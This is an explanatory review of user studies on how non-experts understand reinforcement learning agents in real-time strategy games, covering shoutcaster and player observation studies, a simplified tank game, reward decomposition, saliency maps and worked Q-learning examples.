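# How well people understand reinforcement learning agents in real-time strategy games: user studies of saliency maps, reward decomposition and after-action review

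## What the studies ask: agents, explanations and mental models

Since 2018 a group of researchers, most of them at Oregon State University, has run user studies on whether explanations help people without training in artificial intelligence understand a program that plays a real-time strategy game. The work belongs to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the workings of AI systems understandable to people. Much of that field develops explanation methods but pays little attention to the people meant to use them, as Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) complain in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. The Oregon State studies instead measure what people learn from the explanations.

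### Why strategy games

In a real-time strategy (RTS) game such as StarCraft II, players command units and spend resources to defeat an opponent, without taking turns. Researchers call a program that plays the game an agent. An early decision, such as where to send a few units, may help or do harm only much later, so the reason for a move often depends on later events that an onlooker cannot yet see. The agent also chooses from a very large number of actions. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), the longer report of the 2019 experiment, cites an estimate of about 10^26 possible actions at any moment. The estimate comes from Vinyals and colleagues, who built a StarCraft II agent at the AI company DeepMind. With that many actions, an onlooker cannot check the agent's choice against a list of the alternatives.

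This makes RTS games a demanding test of an explanation but an awkward setting for an experiment. The publicly available games are played under time pressure and take a while to learn. Spectators become so absorbed that they miss the decisions researchers want to ask about, and different spectators notice different ones, but a controlled comparison needs everyone to judge the same decisions. Some researchers have used StarCraft II despite these problems. Anderson and colleagues instead built a small game in which a tank attacks one of four quadrants of a map. Play stops at 14 decision points, where participants predict the agent's next choice. This gives the researchers more control, but what people manage with four targets on a still map may not carry over to a full game.

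### How a reinforcement learning agent chooses

*Reinforcement Learning* (1996), a survey of the field by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, describes reinforcement learning (RL) as learning by trial and error in a changing environment. At each step the agent is in some state, which in a game could be the units on the map, their positions and their health. It takes an action and receives a reward, a number that might be positive for damaging an enemy and negative for damaging a friend. Training pushes the agent towards the actions that earn the most reward over time, without anyone labelling the right ones.

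The agent in the Oregon State game does this by learning Q-values. A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. Once trained, the agent calculates the Q-value of every available action and takes the action with the highest value.

Suppose the tank can attack a big enemy fort or a small one. The big fort is worth more points, but it also does more damage to the tank, and a tank that dies early earns nothing more. With invented numbers:

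| Action | Reward from this attack | Reward expected afterwards | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the big fort | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| Attack the small fort | 70 | 130 | 200 |

The agent attacks the small fort, although a spectator who considered only the immediately available points would have expected it to attack the big one.

The estimates start out worthless and improve with experience. After each action the agent forms a fresh estimate, made up of the reward that it has just received plus the Q-value of its next action, and moves the old estimate a little way towards it:

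Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ Q(s′, a′))

Here r is the reward, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, α (the learning rate) sets how far the estimate moves, and γ (the discount factor) makes later reward count for less than immediate reward. Suppose the small fort's Q-value is 200, the attack earns 90 points, and the next action has a Q-value of 140. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the new estimate is 90 + 0.9 × 140 = 216, so the Q-value moves from 200 to 201.6. Training repeats this step over thousands of games.

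No one writes down a rule such as "spare the tank" in this process. If the agent acts as though it followed one, it does so because its estimates favor those actions. A person who describes how the agent decides is therefore putting into words something that exists in the agent only as estimates.

### Mental models, and two ways to measure them

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how something works, built from experience and used to understand and predict it. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a novice who believes that a computer remembers what was typed only after someone presses "save". This picture is crude, but it lets the novice correctly predict that switching the machine off before saving will lose the work.

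Researchers cannot inspect a mental model directly, so they infer it from what people write and do. The studies covered here mostly use one of two measures. To get a description score, researchers ask participants to write an account of how the agent decides, then grade it against what they know of the agent. To measure prediction accuracy, they stop the game at a decision point, ask participants to name the agent's next action before seeing it, and calculate the share who get it right. Anderson and colleagues used both measures because Hoffman and colleagues, who have catalogued ways of drawing out people's mental models, recommend using more than one. Either measure is a more demanding test than asking people whether they feel they understand, which is roughly what one earlier robotics study did with a yes-or-no question about the robot's objective.

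Prediction matters in its own right. *Why these Explanations?* (Lim, Yang and colleagues, 2019) draws on Tim Miller's work on how people explain things to one another. It lists, among the main reasons people want an explanation, forming a general picture they can use to predict and control what happens next.

The two measures might be expected to rise and fall together. Anderson and colleagues rank prediction above understanding, since they hold that a good mental model lets a person understand the system's behaviour and a very good one lets the person predict it. On this ranking, anyone who predicts the behaviour well should also be able to describe it well.

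Correct predictions may not show that a participant understands why an agent acts as it does. Kulesza and colleagues distinguish functional mental models, which are enough for using a thing, from structural ones, which cover how and why it works. A novice with a functional model of a "save" button can predict perfectly well what it will do. Likewise, a participant who has noticed that the tank tends to go for small forts might predict its choices correctly time after time with no idea why it makes them.

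The opposite failure seems at least as likely. Someone could correctly write that the agent maximises its future score and weighs points now against survival, and still guess wrong between the two forts, because the answer depends on comparing 200 with 160 and the map doesn't show those numbers. Knowing the principle is enough to describe the agent, but predicting its choices also requires the sizes of the quantities, or a shortcut that stands in for them.

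In the experiment by Anderson and colleagues, participants predicted each decision before seeing the explanation of it, so whatever helped them had to carry over from earlier decisions to a new map. Each explanation also covered only one decision, while the written account at the end covered the agent's behaviour as a whole. The design relies on an idea from Hohman and colleagues that enough explanations of single decisions add up to an understanding of the whole, but an experiment could show that idea to be false.

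### What kind of explanation

A person who sees only the Q-values 200 and 160 learns which fort the agent prefers and by how much, but not why. The Oregon State experiment tried two ways of explaining more of the agent's reasoning.

Reward decomposition splits each Q-value into parts, one for each kind of reward. The 160 for the big fort might consist of +220 for damage to enemies and −60 for damage to friends, and the 200 for the small fort of +210 and −10. The agent then expects slightly more reward from damaging enemies at the big fort, but rates it lower overall because of the harm to friends. Reward bars show these parts as a bar chart for each possible action. A saliency map is a heat map of the parts of the game state that most affect the agent's estimate. The researchers compute it by altering one object at a time and recording how far the estimate shifts. A bright patch over a fort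 means that the estimate depends heavily on that fort, but doesn't show whether the fort counts for or against the attack.

To say how these differ, Anderson and colleagues and others in the field use a classification by Brian Lim and Anind Dey, who worked it out for context-aware computing, that is, for devices that respond to their surroundings. It sorts explanations by the question that a user might ask. Lim and colleagues later restated it for machine learning in general, and four of its kinds matter here:

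- **Inputs**: what information is the system working from? (The forts on the map and their health.)
- **What**: what has it concluded in this case? (Attack the small fort.)
- **Outputs**: what results could it produce? (An attack on any of the objects on the map.)
- **Why**: what led from this information to this conclusion?

The full list also has Certainty, Why Not, What If and How To.

Anderson and colleagues class saliency maps as Inputs, the information that goes into the agent's reasoning, and reward bars as Outputs, the result of that reasoning from which the choice follows. The later sections use this classification, though it is open to interpretation. Lim and colleagues count displays of how much each input contributed to a result as Why explanations, which would include saliency maps. Reward bars also partly explain why, since comparing the bars for two actions shows what trade-offs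 the agent made. Either way, the maps show what the agent's estimate depends on and the bars show what it is made of, so a person who sees both has a fuller account than a person who sees only one.

### Is a fuller explanation a better one?

The question of whether fuller explanations are better is older than these games. Anderson and colleagues based their explanations on four principles that Todd Kulesza and colleagues had drawn up for explaining AI systems to non-experts: explanations should be iterative, sound and complete, and should not overwhelm the user.

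An iterative explanation lets people build up their understanding over many rounds, and a game with a series of decision points does this more or less by itself. Kulesza and colleagues borrowed the terms soundness and completeness from formal logic. An explanation is sound to the extent that everything in it is true of the system ("nothing but the truth"), and complete to the extent that it covers all of the system ("the whole truth"). Designers can give up one and keep the other. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) illustrates lost soundness with a neural network explained as if it were a decision tree, a simple chain of yes-or-no questions. It illustrates lost completeness with a 10,000-feature model explained by the ten features that mattered most.

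That second example shows why the last two principles conflict. Leaving things out makes an explanation less overwhelming but also less complete. Kulesza and colleagues suggest ways round this, chiefly choosing a simpler model or reducing the number of features it uses, so that a complete explanation is shorter. Anderson and colleagues did something similar when they shrank the game. Even so, their agent split its Q-values into six kinds of reward and had five saliency maps for each, which gave participants a lot to look at in the eight minutes they had for a typical decision point.

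In 2013, Kulesza and colleagues tested whether fuller explanations overload people. They gave 17 people up to eight song recommendations each, with paper explanations that varied in soundness and completeness, and scored the correct and incorrect statements each person made about how the recommender worked. The group with the soundest and most complete explanations took three of the top four scores, and most of the group with middling explanations scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the fullest explanations to overwhelm people and a middling version to be the "sweet spot". Designers had long assumed that too much explanation was a greater danger than too little. Commercial recommenders gave one-sentence explanations, and some researchers tested only simple ones for fear of overloading people.

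This is the main basis for the expectation, tested in the game experiments, that more complete explanations produce better mental models. The evidence is thin, since the study had only 17 people across four groups, and Kulesza and colleagues presented it as qualitative. Their score was also based on what people said about the recommender, not on whether they could predict its next song, so it supports the expectation for people's descriptions but provides no evidence about their predictions. The 2015 study reports a 52% gain in understanding, but it cannot show that more explanation is better than less, because it compared a traditional system with a new one that let users correct its mistakes as well as read its reasons.

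Overload is still a concern. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, a 2026 user study, tested explanations of the data a model was trained on. Detailed explanations shown all at once did not consistently beat summaries. Releasing the same detail in stages let people take in more with about the same workload as a summary, so how complete an explanation can usefully be may depend as much on how it is delivered as on what it contains.

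Anderson and colleagues asked which explanations would better help people describe the agent and which would better help them predict it, but did not say what they expected to find. They called their explanations complete because every input and output of the agent appeared on the screen. The 2020 report is more careful and treats completeness as a matter of degree. If more complete explanations help people more, participants who see both maps and bars should do better than those who see only one, who should in turn do better than those who see neither.

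### The studies in order

The two earliest studies, both from 2018, used StarCraft II itself and tested no explanations. Jonathan Dodge and colleagues examined how expert commentators explain games, and Sean Penney and colleagues watched experienced players try to make sense of a game they believed an AI was playing. Anderson and colleagues describe the two as studies of supply and demand, meaning the explanations that experts offer and those that people look for.

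The controlled experiment with the purpose-built game followed in September and October 2018. It had 124 participants in four groups, and the 2019 and 2020 reports describe it. At about the same time, Prashan Madumal and colleagues independently ran an online experiment in which 120 people predicted a StarCraft II agent's next action from a short list. Later studies from Oregon State turned from single explanations to how people assess an agent. The researchers adapted after-action review, a US Army debriefing procedure, for reviewing AI agents. They first had people think aloud as they used it, then tested whether it helped people find the agent's faults.

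## Observational studies: how experts and players make sense of StarCraft play

An explanation for non-experts should answer the questions they have. The two early StarCraft II studies therefore looked at which questions come up when people watch a game. *How the Experts Do It* (Dodge, Penney and colleagues, 2017) studied commentators, and *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (Penney, Dodge and colleagues, 2017) studied players. Both papers circulated as drafts in November 2017 and came out in 2018. Every game in the two studies was between human professionals, so neither study involved a real agent.

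### Commentators and players

StarCraft commentators, known as shoutcasters, have to notice what a player is doing, make sense of it and explain it while the game continues. They can't hear their audience, so they have to guess what listeners want to know. Dodge and colleagues thought this made shoutcasters a good model for an automatic explainer. They studied ten games from leading tournaments in 2016 and 2017, each with two commentators, for a total of 16 people. After removing jokes and other filler, they had 1,024 explanations and labelled each one with the question it answered. They based the labels on Lim and Dey's types of explanation and added one for remarks on how good a move was. Two researchers independently labelled the same third of the explanations, reached 80% agreement, and split the rest between them.

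For the other study, Penney and colleagues recruited 20 undergraduates from outside computer science who had at least ten hours of StarCraft experience, and put them in ten pairs. Each pair watched a replay of a 16-minute professional game. The researchers hid the players' names and told participants that one player was an unfinished AI with some flaws. They used a human player because they couldn't find an AI that played well enough. Participants generally believed the story, and one wondered whether the AI was trying to act like a human.

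The pairs could pause, rewind, move around the map and open menus showing what each side was building. They talked to each other as they watched, and wrote down every event they thought critical to the outcome. Afterwards the researchers played back a recording of the session and asked them why they had clicked where they did. Penney and colleagues then sorted the questions partners had asked each other, using the same labels as for the commentators.

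### Many What questions, few Why questions

| Question | Commentators' explanations (of 1,024) | Players' questions (of 202) |
|---|---|---|
| What is happening, or has happened? | 595 (58%) | 148 (73%) |
| What could happen? | 376 (37%) | 16 (8%) |
| How should one play? | 233 (23%) | 9 (4%) |
| How good was that move? | 112 (11%) | 8 (4%) |
| Why did the player do that? | 27 (3%) | 14 (7%) |
| Why didn't the player do something else? | 6 (under 1%) | 7 (3%) |

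The commentators' figures add up to more than 100% because one remark could answer several questions.

It surprised the researchers how rarely Why came up. In Lim and Dey's work on other systems, Why was the explanation people most wanted, and about 19% of participants asked for one. That figure is only loosely comparable with the commentators' 3%, because it is a share of people and the 3% is a share of remarks. Two talkative pairs asked 140 of the players' 202 questions, which could skew the results, but leaving those pairs out changes little. Of the remaining 62 questions, 45 are What questions and only five are Why questions.

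Some of the gap exists because the What label was so broad. It covered anything a player did and anything about the state of the game, including what the previous section called Inputs. "I don't get it, is he expanding?" counted as a What question, although the person asking may well have wanted a reason. Some of the commentators' reasons were also counted under other labels. One commentator said that when four enemy units are on the far side of the map, a player needs to produce more fighters and so fewer workers. Dodge and colleagues counted this as advice on how to play, but noted that it also implies why the player wasn't making workers. The audience therefore heard more reasoning than the 33 explicit Why answers.

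Even allowing for this, players wanted to know a lot about the state of the game. They asked 21 questions about what each side had or was building, 15 about earlier events, and 12 about the general situation, such as what was going on in one corner of the map. Penney and colleagues emphasise how well the commentary matched this demand. It did match players' What questions, but commentators talked about what could happen far more often than players asked about it.

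Dodge and colleagues suggest two reasons why commentators so rarely gave Why answers. Their audience may have known the game well enough not to need them, or the commentators may not have had time, because a Why answer has to connect an earlier moment with a later one while new things keep happening. Saying what a player has done and what might come of it takes less effort and partly serves the same purpose.

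*Explaining How to Play Real-Time Strategy Games*, an older study by Metoyer, Stumpf and colleagues (2010), gives some support to the second idea. The researchers paired five experienced players with five novices for two games of Wargus, an equivalent of the commercial game Warcraft II. The experienced players explained aloud as they played, and the novices could ask questions. The researchers then broke the talk into short statements and labelled each one. About 35% were facts about the game and 12% were instructions such as "Build a farm", but only 8% stated a goal. Yet the same players summed up their strategies neatly in a questionnaire afterwards, so they could put their goals into words. Novices tended to ask questions just after an instruction, and the reply usually began with another fact and hardly ever with a goal.

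The players in the StarCraft II study could pause whenever they liked, so they were under less pressure, but they had other reasons not to ask why. They could question only a partner who knew no more than they did about the AI's reasoning, and Penney and colleagues acknowledge that people may not ask a question if they doubt their partner can answer it. The game was also fairly conventional. Two pairs asked no Why questions and remarked that the play was standard, and about half of the other pairs' Why questions followed something unexpected.

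Kim, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of StarCraft Artificial Intelligence Competition Bots by Experienced Human Players*, had 20 experienced players play against competition bots and rank them. The players' ranking differed from the ranking by competition win rate, partly because the players gave more weight to decision-making. In a larger study, *Performance Evaluation Gaps in a Real-Time Strategy Game*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018) had 45 players, from novices to semi-professionals, play 270 matches against 18 bots. The players' ratings of overall performance had almost no correlation (0.05) with how often the bots beat one another.

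The main complaint in the larger study was again poor decision-making. Bots stuck to their original plan after scouting the opponent, fought on unfavourable ground, and gave up important positions to avoid small losses. The scores for decision-making, human-likeness and overall performance were closely correlated, so players may have been scoring a general impression, but their written comments are specific enough to take seriously. An agent that played like this would probably prompt more Why questions than a professional's game did, so the low counts in the table may not apply to such an agent.

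### Foraging for information

Penney and colleagues used information foraging theory to describe how players searched for answers. The theory treats a person looking for information like an animal looking for food. The prey is the information the person wants, and it lies in a patch, such as a menu or a part of the map. Cues on the screen suggest which patch to try. The person weighs what a patch seems likely to yield against the effort of getting there, and may misjudge both. For instance, one pair took seven steps to find out what a player was building, when a drop-down menu would have shown them in two clicks.

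Researchers had already applied the theory to programmers looking for bugs, who tend to have a few paths to choose from, some of them very long. In StarCraft, most answers are only a few clicks away, but there are many places to click, and what the viewer finds soon goes out of date. Professional players often make several hundred actions a minute. When the researchers asked about particular clicks, 46% were for general monitoring, such as seeing how a fight was going, and another 21% were to check whether something had changed since the last look.

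Pausing and rewinding helped, but took time. The fastest pair finished the 16-minute game in under 21 minutes, but they hardly rewound at all and let many events go by. The slowest pair rewound constantly and took 61 minutes, and one of them still complained that there was "just so much happening all at once". Rewinding also gave people more to remember, because they had to keep track of what they had been looking for when they went back.

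Commentators followed a routine to keep up with the same flood of events. They nearly always kept the list of what each side was building on screen. When a fight looked likely, they often switched to the list of units, and 30 of their 51 visits to that list were for this reason. After the fight, they might bring up each side's losses, which Dodge and colleagues liken to an after-action review. Even with this routine, one pair of commentators watching a fight at one base completely missed an attack that destroyed another.

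The players missed a good deal more. Eight of the ten pairs listed expansions, when a player builds a new base to bring in more resources, among the critical events. Each of these pairs noted at least three, so they apparently thought expansions mattered throughout the game, but only one pair noted all eight in the replay. The researchers attributed nine of the omissions to distractions on the screen, eight of which involved units that were fighting or looked as though they might. Fighting also seems to have distracted players from noticing scouting. They said scouting was important, and it continued throughout the game, but they hardly noted any once the fighting began.

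The number of missed expansions is partly a guess, because a pair that didn't write one down may have seen it and thought it minor. The guess is reasonable when the same pair had noted the expansions before and after it. Pairs most often missed the expansion at 13:45, when the game had hundreds of objects and events. Some also missed the one at 1:30, when there were only 13 objects, so the number of things on screen can't fully explain the misses. Penney and colleagues conclude that an explanation system would need to help people notice important but dull events.

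### From watching to comparing

Studies like these are good evidence of what people look for and what they overlook. They can't show whether an explanation would have improved anyone's understanding, because nobody received one and there was no comparison group. Penney and colleagues also couldn't have graded participants' accounts of how the AI made decisions, because the "AI" was a person whose reasons the researchers didn't know. Neither study tested what audiences learn from shoutcasters, though Penney and colleagues suggest them as possible "gold standards" for explanation systems, and tournaments do pay them to tell viewers what they want to know.

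In *Wait, But Why?*, Robertson, Kokkinakis and colleagues (2021) later tested one of the questions this left open. They showed 111 players of Dota 2, a team battle game, the same ten-minute broadcast with commentary. One group saw only the broadcast, another also had a map with short notes on what was happening (What notes), and a third had a map with detailed notes on why (Why notes). Compared with the group that had no notes, the What group remembered more of the game's events and the Why group reported more mental effort. This fits the idea that Why answers demand too much during a live game. But both results are comparisons with the group that had no notes, so they don't establish that What notes work better than Why notes. The test also measured memory for events, which doesn't show whether viewers understood the reasons for them.

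Robertson and colleagues could choose in advance which events to annotate and ask about, but viewers exploring a full StarCraft game decide for themselves what to note, and the pairs in the 2018 study chose very differently. From the same replay, one pair noted 28 fights and two others noted four each, while two pairs noted no expansions. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) point out in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* that such studies gave people no structured process for assessing an agent, which allowed for wide differences like these.

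If a group that saw explanations described the agent better than another group, the explanations might have helped, or the group might have happened to look at more revealing moments. Larger groups would even out some of these chance differences, but some participants would still miss any given decision. Anderson and colleagues avoided this problem by building a small game that stopped at the same decisions for everyone. But because participants didn't have to search for those decisions, the experiment can't show whether they would have picked them out themselves, which the StarCraft players often failed to do.

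## The simplified game, its agent and the two explanations

### The game

In the game that Anderson and colleagues built, the agent's tank stands in the middle of the four quadrants. Forts, towns, cities and sometimes another tank surround it, with enemies shown in black and friends in white. At each decision point the agent has to attack one of these objects, even if all of them are friends.

Only forts and tanks can attack. Big forts have more health and do more damage than small ones. The agent gains points when enemies lose health or die, and loses points when the same happens to its friends or its own tank. Its attack at the first decision point earned 121 points, with 21 for damaging the target and 100 for destroying it.

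After destroying something, the agent moves to a new map with whatever health it has left. When the tank dies, the task ends and the score becomes final. Participants watched 14 decisions, during which the tank died four times, so there were four tasks of three or four decisions each. The researchers picked the decisions so that every kind of object appeared at least once and some maps had the same objects with different amounts of health.

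Because health carries over, the best target can change even when the objects on the map are similar. For example, saving a tank's health matters less when the tank is about to die anyway.

### Splitting the Q-value into parts

Reward decomposition began as a way of building agents. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built an agent from simpler subagents, each with its own reward and Q-values. A central arbitrator added the subagents' Q-values for each action and chose the action with the highest total.

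In *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, Erwig, Fern and colleagues used the same idea to explain an agent's choices. People who write a reward function usually have several kinds of event in mind, but ordinary training combines the rewards into one number. Erwig and colleagues let the programmer label each reward with its type, so the agent could learn a separate estimate for each type.

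The agent in the tank game has six types of reward: one for damage and one for destruction, for each of enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. If c stands for a type of reward, the agent's overall estimate is the sum of six parts:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Each part has its own neural network. All six networks receive the same seven greyscale images describing the game, each 40 by 40 pixels. Five images show where the tanks, small forts, big forts, towns and cities are, one shows each object's health, and one shows which side it is on. Each network passes these 11,200 numbers through one layer of 64 units and gives an estimate for every possible attack.

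The agent learns with a method called decomposed SARSA. After each attack, it applies the update described earlier for ordinary Q-values, but separately to each type of reward:

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α (R_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′))

Here R_c is the reward of type c that the agent has just received. The researchers set the learning rate α to 0.1 and the discount factor γ to 0.9.

Suppose that the agent has just earned 21 points for damaging an enemy fort. Its old estimate for this type of reward was 50, and its estimate for the next action is 40. The new evidence points to a value of 21 + 0.9 × 40 = 57, so the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 50 to 57, which gives 50.7. The same attack updates the other parts too. In this table, the rewards of 21 and 100 are the ones the agent earned at the first decision point, and the other numbers are invented:

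| Type of reward | Old estimate | Reward received | Estimate for next action | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy fort damaged | 50 | 21 | 40 | 50.7 |
| Enemy fort destroyed | 120 | 100 | 60 | 123.4 |
| Friendly fort damaged | −5 | 0 | −10 | −5.4 |

Training a neural network adjusts its internal settings, rather than estimates stored in a table like this one, so that its output moves towards the new value. After training for 30,000 games, the agent chose well in most situations.

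All six updates use the same next action a′, the one the agent actually takes. This keeps the parts consistent, so the six updates add up to the ordinary update for the whole Q-value. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, show that not sharing the next action can cause problems by testing an older method, HRA, in which each part assumes that the agent will go on to do whatever is best for that part alone.

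Their test used a small grid with gold, treasure, cliffs and a monster. When the HRA agent was directly below the treasure, it kept walking into a wall until the game ended. Stepping up to the treasure would have ended the game immediately, with no chance of gold. The treasure estimate for walking into the wall was calculated as if the agent would go for the treasure next, and the gold estimate as if it would go for the gold. The agent added the two estimates, although its next step could only be towards one of them. Russell and Zimdars had already found that separate learners of this kind produce worse behaviour overall, whereas learners that use SARSA reach the best overall policy.

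### Comparing two actions bar by bar

The invented Q-values used earlier, 160 for the big fort and 200 for the small one, might split into the game's six types of reward like this:

| Type of reward | Big fort | Small fort | Small fort's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy fort damaged | 90 | 70 | −20 |
| Enemy fort destroyed | 130 | 140 | +10 |
| Friendly fort damaged | −15 | −3 | +12 |
| Friendly fort destroyed | −25 | −4 | +21 |
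| Town or city damaged | −8 | −1 | +7 |
| Town or city destroyed | −12 | −2 | +10 |
| Total | 160 | 200 | +40 |

Erwig and colleagues call the last column a reward difference explanation. They also look for the shortest list of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages, which they call a minimal sufficient explanation. Here the small fort's only disadvantage is 20 points, and the 21 points for friendly forts destroyed outweigh it, so the explanation needs only that one advantage.

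Their own example was an agent collecting fruit on a grid where lightning could kill it. It had nine types of reward, one for lightning and one for each of eight fruits. At one point the agent preferred going right to going up, and three of the fruits were enough to explain why. Together they favoured going right by 0.22, while the types that favoured going up did so by a total of 0.20. For the great majority of pairs of actions, a single type of reward was enough to explain the preference.

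The screen in the Oregon State experiment showed separate bars for each attack, so participants had to compare the attacks by eye. With six types of reward and four possible targets, the screen could show 24 bars, plus a total for each target.

Experts can learn a lot from a comparison like this. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft, with rewards for landing safely and smaller "shaping" rewards to guide them, such as one for getting closer to the landing pad. The bars showed that the shaping rewards almost entirely determined the choices of agents that landed well. The crash penalty had hardly any influence, even close to the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most. Watching the craft land would not have revealed this. However, the researchers had trained the agents themselves, so these cases don't show that a newcomer could draw the same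 conclusions.

### Estimates that include random moves

During training, the tank agent sometimes attacked a target at random so that it could learn about attacks it would otherwise never have tried. The chance of a random attack started at 90% and fell to 10%. After training, the agent no longer attacked at random.

SARSA is an on-policy method, so it learns the value of the agent's actual behaviour during training, including its random moves. The reward bars therefore show the expected rewards of an agent that still makes random moves, although the agent participants watched no longer made any.

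The difference can be large. Suppose that every future map has one enemy and three friends, and that attacking a friend loses 100 points. An agent that chooses at random on one turn in ten will attack a friend on 7.5% of its turns and lose an average of 7.5 points per turn. With a discount factor of 0.9 per turn, those losses would total 67.5 points from the next map onwards if the tank never died. The bars for an attack on the enemy would then include a loss of 67.5 points for harm to friends, although the trained agent would never attack a friend.

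Anderson and colleagues trace the real agent's overestimate of the loss from harming its friends to this cause. A loss that applies about equally to every attack has little effect on which attack scores highest, so an agent can choose well even when some of its bars are misleading. The bars did show the numbers the agent used to choose. But the researchers told participants that the bars were the AI's prediction of its future score, and that prediction could be badly wrong.

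Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that reducing random moves isn't a good solution, because the bars also have to be accurate for actions the agent would normally reject, and it can learn about those only by trying them. Their alternative, decomposed reward Q-learning, still explores but leaves the random moves out of the estimates. After each step, it finds the next action with the highest total and updates every part as if the agent were going to take it. They prove that the parts converge on the correct values when the agent stores its estimates in a table, but the proof doesn't cover neural networks.

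The choice of method matters more in some games than in others. In the grid with the cliffs, the SARSA estimates also came very close to the correct values. The tank game may have been harder, because three of its four targets could be friends, so a random attack could easily hit a friend and lower the agent's reward.

### How the saliency maps work

Reward decomposition has to be part of the agent's training, whereas researchers can make saliency maps for an agent that has already been trained.

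Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, made such maps for programs that recognise objects in photographs. They searched for the smallest part of a picture that they could blur to make the program lose confidence in its answer. They argue that the meaning of such an explanation depends on what the change to the picture represents. Painting over part of a picture in a single colour, for example, can create sharp edges that would never appear in a real photograph, and the program may react to those edges rather than to the loss of the object.

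Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, applied a similar method to agents that play simple video games. They blurred one small patch of the screen at a time and measured how much the blur changed the agent's preferences among its actions and, separately, its estimate of future reward. In the table-tennis game Pong, for example, blurring the ball makes its position less certain. If this changes the agent's preferences a lot, the patch containing the ball appears bright on the saliency map.

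Anderson and colleagues adapted Fong and Vedaldi's approach to change whole objects instead of pixels. For any possible attack and type of reward, they made five maps, each based on a different change:

- **Tank**: remove a tank from the map.
- **Friend or enemy**: switch an object to the other side.
- **Size**: turn a big object into a small one, or the reverse.
- **City or fort**: turn a city into a fort, or the reverse.
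- **Health**: raise and lower an object's health by 30%, and keep whichever result differs more from the original estimate.

After altering an object, the researchers fed the changed game to the network and recorded how much Q_c rose or fell. They put all the maps on the same scale by dividing each change by the largest one of its kind found in 16,855 games. The colours run from black for no change through red, orange and yellow to white for the largest change.

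Suppose that the agent is considering an attack on a small enemy fort, and that its estimate for damage to enemy forts is 70. With invented numbers, the fort might appear on four of the maps like this:

| Change to the fort | New estimate | Size of change | Largest change on record | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health down or up by 30% | 58 or 79 | 12 | 40 | 0.3 |
| Small fort becomes big | 100 | 30 | 50 | 0.6 |
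| Fort becomes a city | 20 | 50 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Enemy becomes a friend | 10 | 60 | 100 | 0.6 |

The fort is equally bright on the size map and the friend-or-enemy map, although making it bigger raises the estimate by 30 points and making it a friend lowers the estimate by 60. The maps don't show whether the estimate rises or falls, and they don't show the difference in points because each kind of change has its own scale.

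The researchers computed the five maps for every possible attack, for each of the six reward types and for the total reward. With four targets, that makes 140 maps for a single decision, and the screen showed only some of them.

### What each explanation leaves out

The bars show that the agent predicts it will lose more friendly forts after attacking the big fort, but not whether this is because of the fort's size, the tank's health or something else. Each bar is also an average over the possible outcomes. A bar of −25 could mean a certain loss of 25 points or a one-in-four chance of losing 100, and it doesn't show whether the loss would come on the next map or several maps later.

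The rules deduct points for damage to the agent's own tank, but none of the six reward types is for tanks, so no bar shows this expected loss separately. Someone also has to choose the categories. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019) noted in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* that existing methods either needed prior knowledge of the environment to split up the reward or did without it and performed worse. The method in *CrystalBox*, by Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, also explains decisions by future rewards of different types, but it avoids one of the other restrictions because it works on agents that have already been trained, such as those that control computer systems.

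The researchers altered one object at a time, so the saliency maps can miss combinations, such as two forts that matter only when both are present.

A bright object may not have affected the agent's choice. If a 30% cut in the tank's health lowered the estimates for all four attacks by 30 points, the tank would be bright on the health maps, but the agent would still attack the same target. And when the estimates for two attacks are nearly equal, a change too small to show up on the map could make the agent switch targets.

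Using the two explanations together takes some work. To find out why the friendly-fort bar for an attack is so low, a participant has to look at the saliency maps for that bar and work out whether each bright object raised or lowered it.

### Do saliency maps explain behaviour?

To check their saliency maps against a known answer, Greydanus and colleagues trained some agents to copy an expert player, with a row of "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that gave away the expert's likely next move. Other agents trained on the same games with random hints. The researchers couldn't tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the maps differed clearly because the agents with useful hints relied on the hint pixels.

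They then asked 31 Oregon State students to compare one agent of each kind playing Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. The students first watched ordinary videos, then watched them again with saliency maps, and answered the same questions each time. One question was which agent had the more robust strategy:

| Answer | Videos only | Videos with saliency maps |
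|---|---|---|
| The agent that relied on hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| The agent with random hints | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of people who answered correctly rose from 11 to 18. With the maps, about two-thirds of the students also said that the first agent mainly used the hint pixels.

This is encouraging, but the study was small, and every student saw the videos without maps first. Some may have changed their answers because they had a second look or guessed that the maps were meant to change their minds. The flaw was also ideal for a saliency map to expose, because the agent was relying on a particular part of the screen. Participants in the tank game had to work out how an agent weighs several relevant objects, and a map shows much less about that.

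Greydanus and colleagues also used the maps to explain strategies. Their Pong agent often won with a shot that its computer opponent could not return. While the agent was lining up this shot, the maps highlighted its own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because the opponent was completely predictable. That may well be right, but it is an inference from the map and the rules of the game. The map itself shows only that blurring the ball made little difference at that moment.

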